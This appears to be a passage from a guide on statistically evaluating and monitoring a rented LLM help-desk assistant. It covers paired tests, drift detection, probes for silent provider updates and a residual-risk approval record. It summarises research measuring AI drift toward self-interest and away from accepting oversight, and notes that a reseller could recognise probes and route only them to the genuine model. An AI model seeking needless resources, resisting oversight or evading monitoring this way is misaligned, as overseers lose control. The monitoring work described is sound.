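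The company could not do this calculation from the totals alone. Totals of 900 and 875 are consistent with anywhere from 25 to 225 changed verdicts, and so with a $z$ anywhere from 5.0 down to 1.7. The ledger therefore has to hold the verdict on every item, with an identifier that links it to the same item in other runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work to a tool, kept the outcomes of 5,000 problems under each condition but did not link them across conditions. It had to compare averages of three runs instead, and it acknowledges that McNemar's test would have been stronger and needed no further model calls.

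Pairing and repetition together can make a small battery much more sensitive. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. If their results are treated as separate samples, the difference between their scores must be 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

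The null runs add a second check. If about 60 verdicts normally change between two runs of the same assistant, chance in sampling would typically move the difference by about 7.7 items. The observed drop of 25 is 3.2 times that, and the 105 changed verdicts are well above the usual 60. The help desk therefore has good evidence that something changed on these 1,000 items, and somewhat weaker evidence that customers' questions in general now get worse answers. Neither result identifies the cause, which could still be the grader.

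### Correlated items and a bad hour

The paired test assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the battery consists of 200 customer problems, each phrased five ways. If the assistant gets worse on one phrasing, it probably gets worse on the others. If the changes within each group of five have a correlation of 0.2, the variance increases by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$. The standard error rises to 1.37 points, $z$ falls back to about 1.8, and the drop is no longer significant.

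Correlations like this are common in published tests. When Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The remedy is to group related items and calculate the variance from the groups. A run record therefore needs a group label for each item, which is easy to leave out.

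A temporary serving problem is worse, because the item-level results don't show it. If the search tool timed out for twenty minutes during the re-run, 30 items may have failed together. Asking more questions in the same hour would not help. Suppose that the day's conditions shift each run's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each run has its own conditions, so the standard error of the difference becomes $\sqrt{1.02^2 + 1^2 + 1^2}$, or 1.74 points, and $z$ falls to 1.4. The only way to estimate such an effect is to spread the null runs over different days and servers, so three runs from one September afternoon are not enough.

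Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the related criticism that ordinary confidence intervals leave out the variation caused by prompt wording, the choice of judge model and temperature. These intervals become more misleading as the data grow, because more items narrow the interval around the result for one prompt and one judge without reducing the difference between that result and those from other prompts and judges.

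### The smallest change a battery can detect

Before running a test, the company can work out what it is likely to miss. The usual standard is the smallest true change that a test at the 5% level would catch 80% of the time. This minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Miller gives the formula for paired runs in which the tester takes $K$ answers per item from each version:

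$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across items, of the true difference between the versions, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their prediction noise. For the help desk, the total estimated from the re-run is about 0.104, of which 0.060 is prediction noise, as estimated from the null runs. With one answer per item, the smallest detectable change is 2.9 points. A true drop of 2.5 points would be significant in only about 69% of re-runs, so the company was a little lucky to catch this one. Five answers per item would lower the smallest detectable change to 2.1 points. More answers could not lower it below 1.9 points, because the true difference would still vary across items. To go lower, the company needs more items, and halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many.

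Miller uses the same reasoning to suggest that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In the worked example, detecting a change of 3 points takes 969 questions, but that figure uses $\omega^2 = 1/9$, while Miller's stated assumptions give 1/12. Correcting this lowers the number to about 727. The advice still mostly holds, since real batteries also have prediction noise, which the example sets to zero.

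### Fifty-two weekly tests

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds tolerable for one test. If the help desk runs the battery every week for a year and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent tests is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

Weekly tests that share a baseline run are not independent. If that run scored high by chance, every later week looks like a decline, so false alarms cluster. Averaging several baseline runs reduces this problem, which is another good use for null runs.

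The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test then has to reach the 0.1% level, or 3.3 standard errors, and the chance of any false alarm in the year stays below 5%. This makes the tests less sensitive. The help desk's smallest detectable change rises from 2.9 to 4.2 points, and the re-run with $z$ of 2.4 would not raise an alarm. Holm's version loses less sensitivity. It compares the smallest of the 52 p-values (the probability of so large a change by chance) with 0.05/52, the next smallest with 0.05/51, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. But it needs all the results at once, so it suits a tester who compares twelve models in one afternoon better than one who has to decide every Monday.

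Sequential tests are designed for the Monday problem. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a stopping rule, in which the tester keeps a running measure of the evidence for change and raises the alarm the first time it crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches a change sooner but gives more false alarms. The tester sets the threshold to control false alarms over the whole period, then tries to keep the delay in detecting a change short.

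One kind of sequential test works like a bet. Suppose that each week the help desk gives fresh items to the live assistant and a frozen copy of the September version. If nothing has changed, an item on which the two disagree is equally likely to favour either. The company starts with one imaginary pound. It multiplies its stake by 1.2 whenever only the live assistant fails, and by 0.8 whenever only the frozen copy fails, and raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20 pounds. The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so if nothing has changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. If only the live assistant failed on 65 items and only the frozen copy failed on 40, the stake would be about 18.60 pounds, just short of an alarm, and the company would continue from that stake the next week.

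A betting test of the kind just described can do much better than common practice. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares three detectors of drift in a judge model, all run on the same observations. A rolling $z$-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift on one dataset and 67% on the other. The betting test raised them on 3% and caught between 83% and 100% of the drifts. A calibrated classical detector also raised few false alarms, but it caught one subtle drift only 8% of the time on one dataset and 40% on the other. These figures come from 60 simulated streams per condition, so the exact percentages are rough, but the gap between 75% and 3% is too large to be explained by the small number of streams.

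### When "no significant change" means very little

Suppose the help desk saves money by re-running only 100 items. Six go from pass to fail and four from fail to pass, so the score drops by 2 points with a standard error of 3.2. Someone records this in the ledger as "no significant change", but the data are also compatible with a drop of 7 points. If a re-run has too few items, it will not find a significant change even when performance has changed.

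To show stability, the company has to start by assuming that results have changed by more than it would accept, then test whether the data rule that out. The largest change it would accept is called the margin. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one against a drop as large as the margin and one against an equally large rise. Equivalently, the company can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change fits inside the margin. The table applies a margin of 3 points to four possible re-runs.

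| Re-run (invented) | Change | Significant at 5%? | 90% interval | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 65 lost, 40 gained | −2.5 | Yes | −4.2 to −0.8 | Not shown |
| 1,000 items, 50 lost, 45 gained | −0.5 | No | −2.1 to +1.1 | Yes |
| 1,000 items, 30 lost, 12 gained | −1.8 | Yes | −2.9 to −0.7 | Yes |
| 100 items, 6 lost, 4 gained | −2.0 | No | −7.2 to +3.2 | Not shown |

The two re-runs without a significant change should get opposite entries in the ledger. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point against claims that a compressed model is "near-lossless". Its researchers committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

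The third row, a change that is both real and small, occurs in published work. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compares models' scores in the two languages. On 900 paired items per model, McNemar's test found a difference for four of the twelve models, none larger than 4.8 points, and all twelve passed the equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The paper calls the four "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

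That verdict depends on the margin. Ten points matched the width of *NOLLI*'s difficulty bands, but a ten-point drop in a help desk assistant's score would leave many customers unhappy. The company should choose its margin based on how much harm wrong answers do, and write it in the ledger before the re-run. Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the result can too easily make it just wide enough to accept the change.

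### An instrument with a known resolution

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combines most of these methods in one test of safety-related behaviour. Kaplan uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The test has three batteries. The first covers self-interest (whether the model turns down resources and access it does not need), and the second covers acceptance of human oversight. Each of these has 30 questions, and each question comes in six paraphrases. The third battery has 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate model classifies the replies. Kaplan calculates intervals by resampling whole questions, because he treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit.

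Kaplan first tested the instrument by having every version of every model answer every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 versions, the measured difference on self-interest averaged 0.6 points, and was about 3 points in a typical case. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2 to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

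Kaplan then deliberately created drift by fine-tuning two small open-weight models on medical advice with a known share of subtly harmful answers. After training on only harmful answers, Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned reply on self-interest 12 percentage points less often than after the same training on correct advice (interval 8 to 17 points).

The smallest detectable drift depended on the model and the test battery. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, whose score starts near the top of the scale, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. So an evaluator using a test of this size could record "no drift in harmful requests" even if the model complied with one more harmful request in every ten.

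Where Kaplan found no drift, the paper gives a bound: with reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers stayed within 3 points of the model trained on correct ones. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points worse. The bound was correct but would have misled anyone who applied it to a different setting, which is a strong argument for recording the reasoning setting in the same entry as the score.

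Servers turned out to matter too. Readings of the same unmodified model on different server instances varied by up to about 3 points, and the comparisons that gave the 3-point bound ran across instances. That is as large as the drift the instrument was supposed to resolve. Kaplan reports this openly and advises practitioners to run both versions twice on the same server. The study also has only two small models and drift that Kaplan induced, and Kaplan calculated the detectable effects and bounds after the experiments. It did not test updates that a provider makes, so it has yet to show that the instrument works on the case that most customers worry about. (A customer who only wants to know whether a provider has swapped the model can use more direct tests than a pass rate.)

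### Failures that an average hides

A statistical repeat can seem irrelevant to someone worried about one terrible reply, because an average counts a clumsy sentence and a ruinous promise as one failure each. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to a different NIST document, Princeton researchers object that standard accuracy cannot distinguish a mostly safe system from one whose rare failures cause irreversible harm. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models.

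They therefore measure more than the average. They run every task five times and report how much the results vary, because a company can more easily work around an assistant that always fails the same 50 questions than one that fails a different 50 each day. They also reword the requests and introduce faults in the environment. Finally, they have a language model check each full transcript against a list of rules, quote the evidence for any violation and rate its severity. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, they found that the most common violation across all models was an incorrect charge or refund, which the accuracy scores had not revealed.

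The help desk could add a severity column to its verdicts to catch changes that the pass rate misses. Suppose a re-run again gives 900 passes, but six of the failures promise refunds to customers who are not owed one, on items where the baseline run made no such promise. A paired test on the severe failures alone, six against none, gives a p-value of about 3%. The company would still have to choose its severity categories in advance, since a tester who tries twenty categories afterwards will probably find one that got worse.

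Scoring each behaviour separately helps for the same reason. In a preliminary run, Kaplan averaged seven dimensions of behaviour and found a change of 2.6 points, well within the noise, but the score for one of them, self-interest, had fallen by about 18 points. When Kaplan measured that dimension again with new questions, the drop was 12 points. A smaller drop was expected, because Kaplan had picked the dimension with the largest effect.

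Failures that are rare everywhere take many replies to measure. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and more if several replies come from the same question. The help desk's 1,000 items would produce about four such failures at the lower rate and nine at the higher, too few to tell the rates apart. The help desk can raise the failure rate by writing more items aimed at the failure it fears, but the result then applies only to those items and not to the assistant's ordinary traffic.

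## The case for watching the served model from outside

A customer who rents an endpoint can run a large battery of tests and calculate every error bar correctly, but the results may describe a model that the provider has since replaced. Advocates of outside monitoring conclude that the customer's ledger is unreliable unless someone also probes the endpoint continuously. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for changes that materially affect what users get and that the provider does not disclose.

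Providers announce some changes to models served under a fixed name. DeepSeek's release notes, for example, list ten releases in nineteen months under the name deepseek-chat. Faults are harder to track. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who re-ran a test battery once a quarter could have missed the whole episode.

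### From the safety report to the endpoint

Providers publish safety evaluations, and a customer may want to copy those results into the ledger instead of repeating the tests. That only works if the provider evaluated the same version that the endpoint now serves. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, looked for this link in the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. Its standard required the documentation to identify the exact version evaluated, the endpoint to report an identifier for the version it is serving, and the provider to explain which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow its earlier safety claims. No provider met all three requirements.

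The audit also includes four small probes of live systems. They examined safety replies that redirect the user without refusing, compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, compared languages within one deployment, and repeated deterministic requests over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four, but the probes can't show why. Two DeepSeek endpoints might differ because of quantisation, a filter or a hidden system prompt. The language probe is weak evidence of silent updates, since a model with fixed weights can behave differently in French and English.

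Abraham and Bucknall got a similar result from nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers offer versioned names and seven publish quantitative safety results, yet none gives outsiders a way to trace a reply back to the evaluation of the version that produced it. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not match these names to snapshots. Anthropic came closest, with a report on Claude Opus 4.7 which states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions. In this audit, one person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. Both audits cover only public documentation, and providers may well keep better records internally.

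### Comparing samples of text

If the documentation doesn't make clear which model is served under a name, a customer can compare the served model's output with a reference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, testing whether replies from the two sources could have come from the same distribution. If the model is open-weight, the customer can generate the reference by running the published weights on their own machine. Otherwise, the reference has to be an earlier sample from the same endpoint or a sample from an endpoint the customer trusts.

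Suppose the help desk company rents a second copy of its open-weight model from a managed platform, to handle the overflow on busy days (this arrangement and its figures are invented). The platform advertises 16-bit weights, so the company loads the public 16-bit weights on a spare machine as its reference. It sends 25 prompts to each copy, ten times each, with the same sampler settings. It then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and calculates the share of character positions at which they agree. The test statistic is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

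$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar k_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar k_{\text{host,host}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{ref,host}}$$

The three $\bar k$ terms are the average agreement between two reference replies, between two host replies, and between a reference reply and a host reply. If the averages are 0.31, 0.33 and 0.28, the MMD is 0.08. To find out whether that is large, the company shuffles the labels "reference" and "host" among the replies to each prompt, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only six shuffles give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.006 and the two copies probably differ.

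In simulations with replies of 50 tokens and a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues found that ten replies per prompt gave a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected nearly all substitutions of one model for another, but only about three in four when the models were close relatives, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

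They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. The audit was lenient, because an endpoint could pass by matching either the full-precision or the 16-bit reference. No test cost more than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses, and according to the paper no provider saw the results before publication. The audit is two years old and shouldn't guide anyone's choice of host today, but the method still applies.

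A dollar is a low price for one audit, but hourly audits of many endpoints become expensive. Most of the cost comes from generating long replies, which the next two methods avoid by needing only one token each.

### One token and its log probabilities

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. These can reveal a model change that doesn't alter the text. In the refund example at $T = 1$, the log probabilities of "working", "business" and "calendar" are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Suppose an update changes them to −0.46, −1.29 and −2.37. "Working" is still the most likely token, so at temperature zero every reply starts with the same word as before.

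Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. The log probabilities wobble from one request to the next, for the reasons to do with batches and rounding given earlier, so a simple check for equality would raise alarms all the time. They therefore average each token's log probability over several requests before and after a possible change, and take the mean absolute difference over the $m$ tokens they observe:

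$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{before}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{after}}\right|$$

For the refund example, $S$ is 0.07. If a token is missing from the list the endpoint returns, it is assigned the smallest value on that list. A shuffling test like the one above turns $S$ into a p-value.

The TinyChange benchmark measures how small a change a detector can catch. It makes 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights, or removing some of them. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a higher reading to a changed model than to an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

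Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a repeated set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and model equality testing 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap substantially, so the overall scores alone don't show that tracking is better than the algebra questions. Its advantage is clearer for small changes. When the researchers removed weights, tracking could reliably detect the loss of about one weight in 1,000, the algebra questions one in 16, and model equality testing one in two. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

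At the GPT-4.1 prices assumed in the paper, hourly sampling for a year costs $0.14 with tracking, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. However, tracking at that price makes only one request an hour, so collecting ten readings before a change and ten after it takes twenty hours.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and counted a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public.

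That share needs a correction because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. Assuming the closed endpoints were those of OpenAI, xAI and Azure, an open-weight endpoint changed about once a year on average and a closed one about once every four years. The rate for closed endpoints is based on only three changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

### Border inputs

Only 164 of the 710 endpoints (23%) that the same researchers reached through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Their later method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

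With two candidates whose raw scores differ by $d$, the temperature formula gives the leading token a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

If the two tokens' scores are tied, $p$ is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update moves one score by 0.01. At $T = 1$, $p$ rises to 50.2%, and detecting a shift that small would take many thousands of samples. At $T = 0.001$, $p$ rises to 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough because one of the tokens almost never appears. If the leading token had started two points ahead, the same update would have had no visible effect at low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes undetectable from prompts with one clear favourite and ever easier to detect from prompts with a tie.

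Exact ties should be extremely rare, but they occur in practice because low-precision formats round nearby scores to the same value, and because varying batches push a near-tie one way and then the other. B3IT in effect uses these rounding errors, which are also what make exact replay so difficult.

A customer first sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest available temperature and keeps the ones that give more than one answer. In the main version, the customer uses five of these prompts and samples each 50 times to record how often each answer appears. Every later check samples each prompt three more times and compares the frequencies. If a prompt used to give two answers about equally often and now gives only one, something has probably changed. Three samples can agree by luck, so the method averages over five prompts, and a careful customer would wait for a second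 check to also show a change.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best text-only method, model equality testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much as its rivals comes from this laboratory comparison. TinyChange alters only model weights, so neither study measures how well its method detects a new inference engine, filter or system prompt.

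| Method | What the endpoint must allow | Output per check | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Ordinary text replies | About 10,000 tokens | A reference sample of the same size |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | About 10 tokens | Earlier readings |
| B3IT | A temperature at or near zero, visible first token | 15 tokens | A search for border inputs, usually under 1,500 requests |

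The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. They excluded any endpoint that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the sample leaves out the most expensive models. The method may not work as designed on some of the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7, because customers cannot set the low temperature that makes a tie so sensitive.

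B3IT monitored an earlier, smaller set of 53 endpoints live, with one check a day for 23 days, and flagged eight. That is more than two changes per endpoint per year, well above the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so it's hard to tell whether B3IT found more real changes or raised more false alarms.

### What an alarm leaves open

Providers have confirmed very few of these detections. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of their early log-probability findings, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the eight B3IT alarms matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one, a change that would matter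 to any customer who had approved the old model.

Another confirmed change appears to have been harmless. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with a baseline. When it raised an alarm about the host Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, but nothing suggests that customers got worse answers. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study also looks harmless. The probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a cosmetic edit to the tokenizer.

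So an alarm is a poor guide to quality. Gao and colleagues found that differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps on a set of programming problems. Some of the mismatches came from pairs of endpoints that were both nearly always wrong, but in different ways.

On some endpoints, the alarm hardly ever stops. Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of DeepInfra's copy of Kimi K2 in November 2025 counted as a change, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, was stable throughout. A customer of the first host learns that its behaviour is erratic, but can't use the alarm to pick out an update. (Three of the four authors work for the company that runs the monitor, which has an interest in showing that hosts differ.)

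A probe that detects no change is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test does not prove a model is served faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A prompt as short as "x" will probably never trigger a safety filter or be difficult enough for a router to send it to a bigger model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that few changes leave the first token unaffected, since most realistic updates alter the model's parameters. But if Anthropic is right that changes in a stable model usually come from the software around its weights, the changes its customers should expect most often are the ones that one-token probes are least likely to detect.

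Partial faults are hard to detect for a related reason. If a bug affects 16% of requests at random, about four of a day's 24 hourly probes will encounter it, and the average will move by about a sixth of the full effect. The same dilution helps a dishonest reseller who substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, point out that a reseller could also recognise the probes and send only those to the genuine model. In their test, the model chooses from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and they compare how often it picks each option. With 250 requests, for less than five cents, the test detected most complete substitutions among 16 models. It also raised alarms when only the configuration had changed, so a customer needs more evidence than a failed test to accuse a reseller of fraud.

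Providers can obstruct the cheapest methods without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made one-token probes more expensive there. Contracts are another obstacle. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or contain broad clauses on competing products that could extend to it. Developers seem unlikely to enforce these terms against a company that checks its own supplier, but a public monitoring service would need legal advice.

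### Model names, fingerprints and hashes

A customer can also record any version information the provider reports for a reply. The most common field is the model name in the response, which may be more specific than the name in the request. Some interfaces also return a system fingerprint, a short code that represents the backend configuration. Both take very little space to store, and a change in either is a good reason to rerun tests.

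The customer learns much less if neither the model name nor the fingerprint changes. Abraham and Bucknall stress that the model name is the provider's own assertion, and they found no developer with a public mechanism for checking that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it match the evaluated system. A customer also can't recompute a fingerprint or check which components it covers, so two replies with the same fingerprint may have gone through different safety filters. Setting a seed doesn't guarantee that the provider will keep serving the same snapshot.

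The strongest identifier in the study is a content hash. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployed version by its hash and keeps old versions available, so a customer who recorded the hash in September can request that exact version in December. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version requested, and the hardware may be different. But the example shows that hosts could offer much more than a model name. Together AI similarly publishes the precision of each model it serves, which the other six hosts in the study do not.

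Even perfect identifiers from a provider could not show what the companies between it and the customer do. *the name is not the model* reports that requests to the same model name produced different safety behavior through two routes. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged system prompt. The model may have made the rule up, or a hidden layer may have inserted it, and the caller could not tell which. The test had only 100 cases, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

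### From an alarm to the full battery

The probes are most useful for triggering tests that are too slow or expensive to run all the time. Chauvin and colleagues propose this use for log-probability tracking. Here is how it might work for the help desk's rented copy, again with invented details.

The company checks five border inputs every hour. If the readings stay abnormal for a day, an engineer repeats the check from a second account in case the first has a local fault. The engineer also moves the overflow traffic back to the company's own server, then runs a model equality test on 25 real customer questions to see whether the change affects the replies customers get. Whatever the result, the company runs the full battery of 1,000 items and compares it with the baseline item by item. If the pass rate and the number of severe failures stay within the agreed margins, the company accepts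 the new version, searches for new border inputs and records the episode in the ledger.

The search is necessary because border inputs are specific to one version of a model. They partly carry over between hosts of the same model, but hardly at all between different models.

The full battery should report each kind of behaviour separately, because an average can hide a change in one. Kaplan notes that if the same judge model grades both runs, its biases largely cancel, so the company should not upgrade the judge between them. For a customer who mainly worries about refusals, a narrower test can both detect a change and show what changed. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked which of more than 400 social issues models refused to discuss, and found evidence of policy changes that the companies had not announced.

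Replacing 52 weekly runs of the battery with four scheduled runs and one triggered by a probe also cuts the chance of a false alarm during the year from 93% to 23%. If each run costs $15, the yearly cost falls from $780 to $75. The company will hear about most changes to the weights within a day or two, whereas a weekly test could take seven days.

The ledger still needs the four scheduled runs, because a new filter on refund questions might never affect the border inputs. It should also keep the readings that raised no alarm as well as those that did. A record of hourly checks from September to December is some evidence that the September score still describes the endpoint, which a single dated score can't provide. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes something similar for research. Papers that depend on a rented model would have to include a small set of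 probes that check, for example, whether the model still refuses a given request or produces a valid tool call, along with details of where the results came from.

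## The case for a record of decisions and responsibility

An hourly probe can show that an endpoint has changed, and a re-run of the battery can show how far the pass rate has fallen, but neither settles whether the company should keep the assistant running or who is entitled to decide. Suppose that in mid-September a help desk customer complains that the assistant gave her name and order number to a stranger (all the help desk's details here are invented). The managing director will ask whether anyone saw this in testing, what they did about it, and who agreed to launch anyway. The company might be unable to answer even if it had kept every setting, seed and verdict.

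People who want the ledger mainly for accountability think each entry should record a decision before anyone asks about it. The entry should name the person who accepted the remaining risks and give the date, what that person knew, the conditions of the acceptance and the day it expires. The test results serve as evidence for the decision.

### Residual risk

The idea of residual risk comes from safety engineering. In ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, it means the risk that remains after a manufacturer has added safeguards. The manufacturer first sets the level of risk it will accept. For each hazard, it adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high and no further safeguard is practicable, the manufacturer has to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. It then judges all the residual risks together, since many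 small risks may make a device dangerous overall, and tells users about the significant ones. An inspector should be able to trace any hazard through the manufacturer's file, from the first analysis to the judgement on the remaining risk.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to document residual risks for the people who buy or use a system, and for executives to take responsibility for decisions to deploy. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, is more specific about approval, requiring designated managers to approve the plan for treating risks and to accept the residual risks.

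None of the three sets an acceptable level of risk for AI. A manager could follow them all and accept a leak that most people would find intolerable, but her colleagues could at least see that she had accepted it.

### One complete entry

Some of the company's support pages quote old customer tickets as examples, and a few still contain names and order numbers. When the search tool returns one of these pages, the assistant may repeat those details. Before the launch, an engineer wrote a script to strip the details from the search index, then tested the assistant with the script running. He drew 1,000 questions at random from those customers sent in August and asked each one once. Two colleagues read the replies and found three that revealed another customer's data.

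| Field | Entry of 1 September 2026 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant reveals another customer's name or order number |
| Evidence | 3 leaks in 1,000 trials, with the run record and all replies on file |
| Estimate | 0.3%, 95% upper bound 0.9% |
| Likely harm | About 6 leaks before expiry, or 17 if the rate is at the upper bound |
| Safeguards | Script that cleans the index; instruction in prompt version 4. Nowak confirmed on the live server that both were active |
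| Not tested | Deliberate attempts to get data, long conversations, languages other than English |
| Owner | Piotr Nowak, support engineer, who will remove the old tickets by hand by 21 September |
| Approver | Helen Marsh, director of customer service |
| Dissent | Sana Iqbal, data protection officer, wanted to delay the launch until the tickets were gone |
| Conditions of use | English only, at most 500 conversations a week, staff read every reply within a day |
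| Expiry | 28 September 2026. Renewal needs a new test and a new signature |
| Withdrawal threshold | 5 leaks in a week, or a single leak of an address or payment detail |

The owner has to reduce the risk, and the approver accepts it in the meantime. If Nowak held both roles, he would be judging his own work. Marsh can also stop the launch, and her signature would mean little if she could not.

Many readers will side with Iqbal, since the company could have avoided most of the expected leaks by waiting about three weeks. Her objection stays in the entry even though Marsh overruled her. If the leaks turn out worse than Marsh hoped, the entry will show that the company had considered waiting.

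The expiry date keeps a temporary decision from becoming permanent just because everyone forgot about it. The withdrawal threshold can end the decision sooner, during the four weeks, and the company can check in advance whether five leaks a week is a sensible threshold. If the leak rate stays at 0.3%, a week of 500 conversations will produce five or more leaks only about 2% of the time. If the rate is 1.5%, 87% of weeks will reach the threshold.

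### Where the 0.9% comes from

The simple standard-error formula works badly for rare failures. With 3 leaks in 1,000 trials, it gives a 95% interval from −0.04% to 0.64%, and a leak rate can't be negative. An exact calculation instead finds the rate $p$ at which three or fewer leaks would be an unlikely piece of luck:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{1000}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{1000-k} = 0.025$$

The solution is 0.87%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval that starts at 0.06%. The entry rounds it to 0.9%. Some testers put the whole 5% on one side and would report about 0.8% from the same data, so the ledger should note which convention it uses. Under either convention, the true rate could be well over twice the observed rate.

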